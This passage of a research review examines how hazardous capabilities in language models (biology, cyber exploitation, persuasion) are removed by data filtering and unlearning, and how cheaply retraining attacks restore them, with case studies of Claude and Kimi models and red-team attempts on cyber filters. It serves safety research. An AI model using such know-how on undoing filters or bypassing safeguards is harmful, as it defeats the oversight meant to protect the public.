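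That is a large relative gain, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for the attack cost under $100. They treat its 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

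Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. One test used 1,000 questions about biology papers, asked with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models do badly even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of them held up when models were retrained and then asked the questions with the abstract.

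The result makes sense if the filter removed facts but left the model's ability to read and reason intact. It also means that filtering offers less protection against a hazard when the facts removed from training are easy to look up.

The filter may have worked only because the target was precise knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic text and found that their models sometimes became easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a tendency such as rudeness needs no exact information and can arise from almost any text, whereas a laboratory technique appears in only a small share of documents. This gives little indication of whether filtering would work on procedures such as debugging, which need precision but appear in many documents.

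### Filtering medicine word by word

When a document mixes harmful and harmless text, a filter that removes whole documents either loses the harmless text or keeps the harmful passages. For example, a newspaper article about a hospital's budget might contain one sentence on drug doses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the offending words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep.

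To find the medical words, they labeled part of their text using an existing model's internal features that respond to medical content. They then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole training set. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each word, so it can distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus.

Masking leaves a medical word in the text but never trains the model to predict it. Removal replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model doesn't even see it as context. For the same loss of medical capability, both methods damaged the model's biology capability less than document filtering did.

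Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown in computation:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For a model with 1.8 billion weights, removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could match it on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30. The exact figure for removal is uncertain because it seems to be an extrapolation beyond the models in the study. The smallest, with 61 million weights, probably used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest.

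The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned from other text, so it doesn't show how much more training an attacker with medical text would need. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical articles, the model with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Masking needed three times as many as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering was therefore only slightly harder to undo than unlearning, while hiding the words from the model made a large difference.

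A later experiment suggests that developers can do better than filtering alone. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of the text, then added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here ordinary training kept repairing the general damage. The table shows how many tokens of medical articles a model with about a billion weights had to be trained on before it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

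| Treatment | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering with removal | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million |

A model can thus be harder to teach a subject than one that was never trained on it, so a filtered model is a benchmark for resistance but not an upper limit. The absolute numbers are still small, since 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. On medical exam questions, the model's advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

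### Do larger models recover more easily?

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to catch up. The falling share is less alarming than it sounds because the larger models were also pretrained on more text, so the share would fall even if the number of tokens needed stayed the same. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with document filtering alone, a model with 113 million weights needed 0.13 million medical tokens, and one nine times as large needed 0.10 million. The number fell by about a quarter, while the share fell by a factor of 12.

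Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend when every model trained on the same amount of data. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, leaving out all proteins from viruses and their close relatives. Larger models lost more from the filtering. Although they learned faster per step, they needed a larger share of their training tokens to recover because they had more to catch up on.

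When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the model got worse mostly on those families, so it had learned little about them from the remaining proteins. Recovery can therefore be cheap even when the rest of the data helps little. The most expensive recovery took less than $80 of computing time.

### How much the remaining text teaches

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a skill comes from examples of that skill and how much from everything else. They trained models on chess and Othello games, text strings that describe molecules, nested brackets and web text. The largest chess model had 3 billion weights, and the largest web-text models had 7 billion.

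Their main method resembles masking. In chess, for example, they chose positions where the player to move is in check, which account for about 7% of moves. The model saw people's replies to check but was trained to predict only a fraction $f$ of them, from none ($f=0$) to all ($f=1$).

A model that plays better chess also tends to handle check better. Marosi and Antal therefore compared models with the same background loss, meaning models that predicted all the other moves equally well.

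For one position, let $q$ be the probability of a legal reply as a share of the combined probability of legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger. The odds are $q/(1-q)$. If the skill's own examples and the rest of the data each contribute in proportion to their weight, then

$$\text{odds}(f)=f\,\text{odds}(1)+(1-f)\,\text{odds}(0)$$

Dividing by the fully taught model's odds and taking logarithms gives the loss from withholding examples:

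$$\operatorname{logit}q(f)-\operatorname{logit}q(1)=\ln\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau},\qquad \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}=\frac{\text{odds}(0)}{\text{odds}(1)}$$

The logit is the log-odds. The quantity $\tau$, called corpus support, measures how much the rest of the data teaches a skill relative to what the skill's own examples add. If $\tau=0.15$, the rest of the games teach as much about check as 15% of the examples of check would.

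Suppose a fully taught model has a competence of 0.90, so its odds are 9. With $f=0.1$ and $\tau=0.15$, the multiplier is $0.25/1.15=0.217$. The odds fall to 1.96 and the competence to 0.66. The next table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Examples kept | Competence if τ = 0.15 | Competence if τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.54 | 0.12 |

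These two values of $\tau$ are close to the ones in the chess models. Corpus support fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 as the models improved, so the gap between taught and untaught models widened. The untaught model still improved over that period, with its odds rising 1.5-fold, but the fully taught model's odds rose fivefold.

The calculation applies to a single position. A score pooled over many positions moves only 0.55 to 0.67 times as far in log-odds, partly because the model already handles some positions almost perfectly and others very badly. With a factor of 0.6 and a tenth of the examples, a pooled score of 0.90 would fall to about 0.78 instead of 0.66 in one case, and to about 0.71 instead of 0.50 in the other.

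With no parameters fitted to the partly taught models, the relation predicted the losses of 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.04 in log-odds. It also worked fairly well for country capitals in web-text models with 7 billion weights, with a typical error of 0.14. For six other skills, it missed by 0.26 to 1.7, and the largest error exceeds the whole effect of withholding 90% of the examples in chess. Marosi and Antal could describe those six skills with the same formula only after fitting its parameters to each one.

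### What an untaught chess model knows

The untaught models had seen people's replies to check but were never trained to predict them. To rule out learning from those replies, Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. They tested these models on the first check in other games. The models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully taught models and 29% for random guessing.

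However, a model trained on checks but not on replies to them learned which replies were sensible without learning to rule out all other moves. It put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for the model trained on replies too.

When training on replies to check resumed, the model quickly learned that it had to respond to the check. The first million tokens, 0.9% of what a new model needed to learn the skill, moved a third of its probability away from moves that ignore the check, without changing its ranking of the legal replies. This small change completed a procedure that the model had mostly learned from other positions, whereas the small change in the letter-counting experiments hid an old procedure.

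Some parts of the skill did need their own examples. A player can answer a check from most pieces by blocking the line of attack, but a knight's check can't be blocked. Marosi and Antal taught one of the models that had never seen a check to answer knight checks, which raised its probability of making a legal move in those positions from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%.

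Restoring the skill also took only a small change to the network's weights. Training one of the later layers, or a small set of added weights, was usually enough, though it took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training the whole model. In chess models with 64 million weights, the researchers also took the change that completed the skill at one stage of training and added it to later versions of the same model. Those versions then replied legally about 60% of the time without further training. A skill can therefore draw on general knowledge spread across a network and still need only a small change to become usable.

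### The cost of bringing an ability back

The next table shows how many tokens it took to teach a model a withheld skill later, as a percentage of the tokens that a similar model needed to reach the same level from scratch.

| Ability withheld | Model | Level to reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to check in chess | 9.7 to 431 million weights | 60% probability on legal moves | at most 0.10–0.78% |
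| Closing a ring in a molecule's description | 9.7 and 24 million weights | 60% probability on the right digit | 2.0–3.0% |
| Making verbs agree with subjects | 7 billion weights | 85% preference for the right form | 2.7–5.6% |
| Capitals of countries | 7 billion weights | 20% probability on the right capital | 1.1–22%, or not reached |
| The programming language Rust | 7 billion weights | half the gap in predicting Rust terms | 2.1% |

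The chess figures come from the most advanced version of each model and exclude 50 preparatory steps that restored the training algorithm's settings. These steps used none of the withheld examples, but counting them raises the figures to 3.1–7.5%.

The abilities can't be ranked from the table, because the models differ in size by a factor of several hundred and the levels are not equally demanding. The number of tokens needed also depends heavily on when the examples return. For capitals, the two most advanced models needed 1.1% and 1.8% of the original tokens. Versions from earlier in training needed 11–22%, and from the three earliest points neither model reached the level, even after more than a third of the original tokens.

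Capitals and verb agreement allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because Marosi and Antal restored both in the same models at the same points in training. Agreement came back with little training every time, while capitals came back only in the more advanced versions. This suggests that general progress in language helps more with a grammatical habit than with a list of facts. But the levels still differ, and the capitals were not completely hidden, because the researchers withheld only mentions that came shortly after the country's name. The model could still have learned from sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France".

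Rust is closest to the procedures that worry developers, and in this case the researchers filtered out whole documents, leaving 3% of the Rust text in place. The model later closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms after further training equal to 2.1% of the original tokens, three quarters after 3.4%, and nine tenths after 13%. When it was asked to write 212 functions, the share of its programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model after the same extra training. The share that passed their tests rose from 3.8% to 6.3%, and neither model could write Rust competently.

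The 2.1% figure makes recovery look easier than it was, because it leaves out the Rust that slipped through the filter. With that Rust included, the model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy. In chess, models that had trained on 3% of the relevant positions later needed only a quarter as much training as models that had trained on none, so even a small leak can greatly reduce the training an attacker needs.

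### Is the saving specific to the skill?

An advanced model might just learn any new rule faster. Marosi and Antal tested this with a control rule that swapped the labels of the moves according to a fixed scheme, so the right answer to a check was always a move other than the real answer. A new model learned this rule as easily as the real rule, to within 6%. Models that had learned chess without practising replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the control rule as to learn the real one.

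The rest of the games had therefore prepared the model specifically for the real rule. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the swapped answers contradict what the model knows about chess, which could take extra training to overcome. General learning speed also matters. In one small model, the real rule returned with 0.8% of the training it originally took, and the swapped one with about 10%, so a model already trained on chess learned even a nonsense rule much faster than an untrained model would.

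The result was similar for capital cities. Teaching the most advanced version of one model to match each country with the wrong capital took 12 times as many tokens as teaching it the correct matches. For a new model, it took only 1.3 times as many.

The cost of a return also followed a simple pattern. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the level to reach minus the log-odds that a fully taught model has already achieved at the same background loss. When $x$ is zero or negative, one line fitted to chess, web text and molecules gives

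$$\text{cost}\approx10^{-0.53+0.97x}$$

If the target is a competence of 0.60 and a fully taught model at the same stage has a competence of 0.75, then $x=-0.69$ and the untaught model needs about 6% of the original tokens. If the fully taught model has reached 0.90, then $x=-1.79$ and the untaught model needs about 0.5%. Individual results typically differ from the line by a factor of about two, and the percentage of tokens needed fell more slowly for molecules than for chess and web text.

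The formula uses the competence of a model trained on the material, because the score of a model trained without it barely predicts how hard the ability is to restore. When Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models scoring near the bottom, they correctly predicted which would recover more easily in 85% of cases using $x$, but in only 53% using the models' scores, which is close to chance. A near-chance score after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the ability will be hard to restore.

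### Never taught against taught and removed

Marosi and Antal also compared suppression with the ideal case of filtering, in which a model was never taught the skill. They took chess models that could reply to check and removed that skill by gradient ascent, by a form of RMU, or by further training without the relevant examples for a short or a longer period. They then trained both these models and the never-taught ones on replies to check, and measured how much training each needed when starting from the same probability of a legal move.

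The never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target as the models that had once had the skill, depending on how it had been removed. The difference was even clearer when only a tenth of the relevant examples were restored. In that case, 51 of the 52 models that had once had the skill reached the target, compared with 5 of the 13 never-taught ones. Half of the 52 had already reached the target during a short warm-up that included none of those examples.

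Models treated with gradient ascent were the least stable. Within 12 steps of ordinary chess training that included no practice at check, their competence rose to 0.81–0.91, while the never-taught models barely changed. UNDO narrows this gap by damaging a suppressed model's weights and then repairing them.

The advantage of never teaching a skill varied with the skill. For closing rings in molecules, never-taught models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as suppressed models needed to relearn it. For verb agreement, in models with 300 million weights, they needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, so in at least one case the suppressed model was slower.

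Filtering may have little room to outperform suppression on verb agreement. The never-taught models learned it with about 2% of the original tokens, so the rest of their training text had already taught them most of what they needed. Most of the removal methods had also failed to reduce the skill to the never-taught level, and the comparison rests on seven cases. Still, it suggests that filtering has less advantage over suppression when much of a model's training text teaches the ability. Debugging is probably more like verb agreement in this respect than like a rare fact about a toxin, although nobody has made the same comparison for debugging.

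### Why did the biology stay away?

These recoveries took little retraining, which is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where models of nearly the same size resisted 300 million tokens of retraining. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of those models' pretraining data, while their own Rust experiment ran for 13% of the model's training tokens. On this view, the attack on the biology models was too short.

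That explanation is incomplete because it ignores how many of the tokens were relevant. The 300 million tokens were all about hazardous biology, whereas only about 0.2% of the ordinary web text that restored Rust was Rust. Nine tenths of the Rust gap closed after roughly 760,000 tokens of Rust, and the attack on the biology models used about 400 times as much relevant text. Those models had also been pretrained on about 140 times as much text as the Rust model, and according to Marosi and Antal, a model that has made more general progress should recover with less training.

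The breadth of the filter probably explains part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of all documents, including much of the biology surrounding their target, while the Rust model had other programming languages to learn from. In chess, corpus support fell by 63% when the researchers also withheld practice at related positions where a move could expose the king, compared with 19% or 33% when they withheld random groups of positions.

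The tests also differ. A model can quickly get better at predicting the next term in a Rust program, or the next word of a medical article, as it picks up common vocabulary and style. Answering a WMDP question requires a particular fact, which may appear rarely or not at all in the retraining text. This difference could also explain why Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.10 million tokens to undo document filtering by their measure.

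The strength of the attack may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues retrained with a learning rate of 0.00002, less than a tenth of the rate in the Rust experiment, and they acknowledge that other attacks could recover more. They published their models, so others could repeat the retraining at a higher rate and measure both how well the models predict biology papers and how many questions they answer. If prediction recovered long before question answering, the two sets of results would mostly be measuring different things.

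## Which hazardous capabilities can realistically be removed?

A hazardous capability usually combines several kinds of ability, and some are much easier to remove than others. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs particular facts, but also has to make a laboratory procedure work and find out why when it fails. We can roughly predict how removable a hazardous capability is by considering these parts separately.

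### What each hazard rests on

Much of the danger in biology and chemistry depends on rare technical facts. These facts are the best candidates for removal because they appear in few documents and are hard for a model to work out from the rest of its training. Filtering the pretraining text worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, while suppressing facts in a finished model usually left them recoverable. Most of this evidence concerns biology. Chemistry could be harder if a model can derive some of the missing details from general principles, which a filter would leave in place.

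Practical know-how is what a person needs to make a written procedure work. An experienced baker, for example, can tell why a correct recipe produced flat dough and what to change. A developer could filter out the laboratory know-how that is written down in protocols and discussions. But much laboratory know-how is general troubleshooting, which a model can learn from harmless experiments or even from texts about car repair. The chess models that never practised replying to check learned most of the skill from other positions but did badly when they had to block the attack. A model trained without hazardous protocols might similarly be good at troubleshooting but have a few specific gaps, though this is a low-confidence guess because it is based on a board game.

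Finding and exploiting software flaws relies on programming and reasoning. A model has to read code closely, notice where the code's assumptions could fail, then build an attack in many steps and test each one. Knowing facts about particular systems helps, but most of the work resembles debugging. The evidence on learned procedures suggests that any change that removed most of this ability would also damage ordinary programming.

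Persuasion depends on general language skill and an understanding of people. The same techniques can convince an elderly patient to book a flu vaccination or to hand over bank details. The closest evidence is on toxic language, where even a training objective designed to reduce it had only a modest effect. Filtering the training data also looks impractical, since a model can learn persuasion from advertisements, speeches, novels and private letters.

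A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 describes tests involving harmful influence campaigns. The finished model refused to take part, and a version without safeguards remained well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. But running a campaign also takes planning and coordination, so the second result doesn't show that the model's individual messages were unpersuasive.

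### Why a low WMDP score can mislead

WMDP's multiple-choice questions test hazardous knowledge, which is different from the ability to carry out an attack. A model could have either one without the other.

The difference is especially large in cybersecurity, because a model working as an agent can read documentation, run code, see the error message and try again. WMDP allows none of this. Let $k$ be the chance that a model remembers a fact it needs, and $r$ the chance that it can find the fact if it doesn't remember it. The chance that it ends up with the fact is

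$$k+(1-k)\,r$$

Suppose unlearning lowers $k$ from 0.8 to 0.3, and a task needs five independent facts. The table shows the chance that the model gets all five right.

| How easily the model can find missing facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Easily ($r=0.9$) | 90% | 70% |
| Rarely ($r=0.1$) | 37% | 0.7% |

The same loss of memory hinders a model only slightly when the facts are well documented, but nearly prevents it from doing the task when they are obscure. These numbers are invented, but the filtered biology models behaved similarly, answering questions about a paper well once its abstract was in the prompt. A low cybersecurity score on WMDP is therefore very weak evidence that a model can't carry out an attack. A low biology score is somewhat better evidence, though it also gives little information about practical know-how.

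*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that WMDP and similar benchmarks measure suppression well but cannot certify removal when an attacker can retrain the model or search systematically for prompts that bring the knowledge back.

Tests that require the model to act are more informative about hacking. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws, since fixed, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It awards credit for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Another test, called a cyber range, places the model in a simulated computer network and gives it a goal such as stealing data. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

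### What Anthropic left out of Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A week later it released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, meaning to lower them without lowering its other capabilities. The journalist Bathgate wrote in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* of being unable to remember another developer deliberately weakening one of its leading models.

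It is unclear whether the attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber ability during training worked. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, while Anthropic reported notable gains in software engineering over the same period. A successful reduction would produce this pattern, but confirming that it was the cause would require comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports higher scores than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests with the safeguards off, though still far below Mythos Preview.

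Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements. Leaving out this training is a smaller step than removing security-related text from the pretraining data, which Anthropic does not describe doing. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Claude Mythos 5, which is better at hacking. Anthropic ran all the tests with its safeguards off.

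| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks that took full control | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
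| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 produced about 50 times as many full exploits on ExploitBench as Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had not trained it to do so. It also found flaws in open-source software almost as often as Mythos 5, but it was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning them into working attacks. On the Firefox test, it closed only 55% of the gap in complete exploits between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

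One explanation is that finding flaws resembles ordinary debugging, which every good programming model learns, while exploiting them takes techniques that ordinary programming rarely needs. If so, leaving out cyber training mainly limits a model's ability to exploit flaws. But the two models differ in other ways. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of the difference to the missing training and suspects that Mythos 5's larger size also matters. Training a second Opus 5 with cyber tasks included would show how much each factor contributes.

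The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found less of a difference. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges. The model completed one, The Last Ones, in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a harder range with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not complete the third range, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once they had access.

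The ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can often advance through planning and well-known techniques without writing a difficult exploit. This could explain why Opus 5 did relatively better there. Leaving out cyber training may therefore reduce a model's ability to write difficult exploits while barely affecting its ability to carry out attacks that don't need them. However, the ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no human defenders to act on the alerts.

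### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison of the same model with and without a reduction in hacking skill, which Anthropic had not done. Moonshot planned to release the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for anyone to download. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws as its later training continued. It traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever works. For the public version, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

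In Moonshot's in-house test, the model had three attempts to take control of each target using recently disclosed flaws in real software. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the public version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cut therefore cost 9.5 percentage points of a 57-point improvement, or about 17%. That understates its effect a little, because a score near 100% has little room to rise, and the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. If all tasks were equally hard and the three attempts independent, the success rate on a single attempt would be

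$$p_1 = 1-(1-p_3)^{1/3}$$

where $p_3$ is the success rate within three attempts. This gives about 54% with the security material, 43% without it and 13% for K3, so the cut would have cost about 28% of the improvement. By either measure, the model made more than 70% of its progress without the material Moonshot removed.

This much hacking skill may not have come from programming alone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Whatever K3 had already learned about security was presumably still there for the later training to build on. Filtering out security text from the start might have removed more of the skill.

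The results for K3 suggest that general programming skill isn't always enough. AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 in July, and The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 took full control in none of the 41 cases, while the American models did so in 20. Yet K3 was much closer to them on general benchmarks. The Decoder speculates, based on an accusation by an American official, that K3 may have learned partly from Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If this is right, K3's training data had effectively been filtered by accident, and three months of further development was enough to overcome most of the effect of that filtering.

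An outside test confirmed that the public version of K3.1 Pro was still highly capable at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. K3.1 Pro was the first model with public weights to reach this level.

These cases are choices that companies made while training products, not controlled fine-tuning experiments. Moonshot's comparison comes closest to an experiment, but Moonshot withheld material from a model that was still being trained, and nobody measured how easily the missing skill could be restored. The cases support the prediction that a model will mostly keep an ability that depends on programming and reasoning, even when examples of that ability are removed from its training data, but they don't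 show how well unlearning would work on a finished model of this size.

### Models behind a service and models anyone can download

How thoroughly a developer needs to remove a capability depends on how much access an attacker has to the model. When a company runs a model on its own computers, users can only send it text and read the replies. The company can check each request, refuse some users and correct its filters later. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model or run it without filters, and the company can't recall the copies.

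According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, suppression is enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text to ordinary users. For hazardous knowledge, the survey considers true forgetting the minimum meaningful defence, because a determined attacker may have the weights. It also notes that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts, which makes unlearning look safer than it is for models with public weights.

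Anthropic relies mainly on controlling access. For Opus 5, a probe reads the model's activations during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which blocks them or lets them through. Anyone may ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps the people who maintain it. The system blocks the same request for compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need help, but security professionals can apply for an exemption. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, so it also uses filters, access controls and protection against theft of the weights in those fields.

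Outside testers found these cyber filters hard to defeat. One firm spent about 100 hours trying and completed a single harmful task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. A second firm spent about 16 hours without success, and a third made 150 automated attempts at each task and completed none.

Partial removal can add to the protection such filters provide. Suppose a model would always succeed at a harmful task, a filter stops 49 of every 50 attempts, and partial removal halves the model's success rate on the rest. Then one attempt in 100 succeeds. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can skip the filter, and one attempt in two succeeds. Partial removal probably helps a company's service less than this example suggests, because people skilled enough to get past a filter may also be better at helping a weakened model.

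Unlearning methods that scramble activations, such as RMU, might interfere with the filter. Anthropic's probe works only if the model's activations differ between hacking and harmless programming, and scrambling could blur that difference. A developer would then have to retrain the probe and test the two defences together.

### Is partial removal worth having?

Sceptics argue that suppression is shallow and that a skill's bad uses can't be separated from its good ones. The evidence on procedures largely supports them. They can also cite Moonshot's own figures, in which a rival public model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks. An attacker who finds the weakened K3.1 Pro inadequate can download DeepSeek's model instead.

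Supporters of partial removal reply that it only has to make attacks harder or delay the spread of a capability. Mowshowitz expects that keeping a model smaller and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long", but thinks it can gain time and give defenders more access in the meantime. For example, Opus 5 is less capable at hacking than Anthropic's strongest models, so the company could permit more security work. Anthropic says that the filters on Opus 5 intervene 85% less often than those on its stronger model Claude Fable 5.

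According to Maier, Moonshot made the cut because it did not want a public model to push the limits of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind commercial models that have been available for at least three months. The company also argues that public models help defenders, such as small teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. This argument counts against removing too much, because a cut that takes away the ability to find flaws as well as exploit them would deprive those teams of a tool, while well-funded attackers may have others.

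Moonshot's cut probably caused only a short delay. K3 and K3.1 Pro appeared about three months apart, and the cut removed 17% to 28% of the improvement over that time, which equals two to four weeks of progress if hacking ability would otherwise have risen steadily. AISI estimated in July that public models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, and says this gap gives advance notice of what will soon be available without safeguards. A few extra weeks help only if defenders use them, for example to fix known flaws before attackers can exploit them more easily.

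Partial removal is easier to justify in biology, where filtering the training data resisted retraining much better than safeguards added afterward. An attacker would also need suitable text and enough expertise to recognize it. A model's size also provides some protection, because retraining a model with nearly three trillion weights, like Kimi K3, takes far more computing power than retraining one with seven billion. That protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper and small models improve.

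The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different hazards in mind. Making a capability harder to recover matters most when few people could do the harm without help, the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere, and no comparable model is available. Rare biological facts come closest to meeting these conditions, and hacking currently meets none of them well. The table gives the most promising approach for each hazard.

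| Hazard | Underlying ability | Most promising method | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts in biology and chemistry | Recall of facts, with some connected knowledge | Filtering pretraining text, with access controls where a company runs the model | Moderate for biology in models of about 7 billion weights; weak for chemistry and for much larger models |
| Practical know-how | Connected knowledge and general troubleshooting | Filtering specific protocols, with access controls | Weak, and mostly inferred from other abilities |
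| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Programming and reasoning in many steps | Access controls; leaving out security tasks gives a partial reduction | Moderate that leaving out such tasks is not enough; no controlled test of removal in a large model |
| Persuasion | General language skill and an understanding of people | Training the model to refuse, and monitoring for organized campaigns | Weak, and based partly on the results for toxic language |
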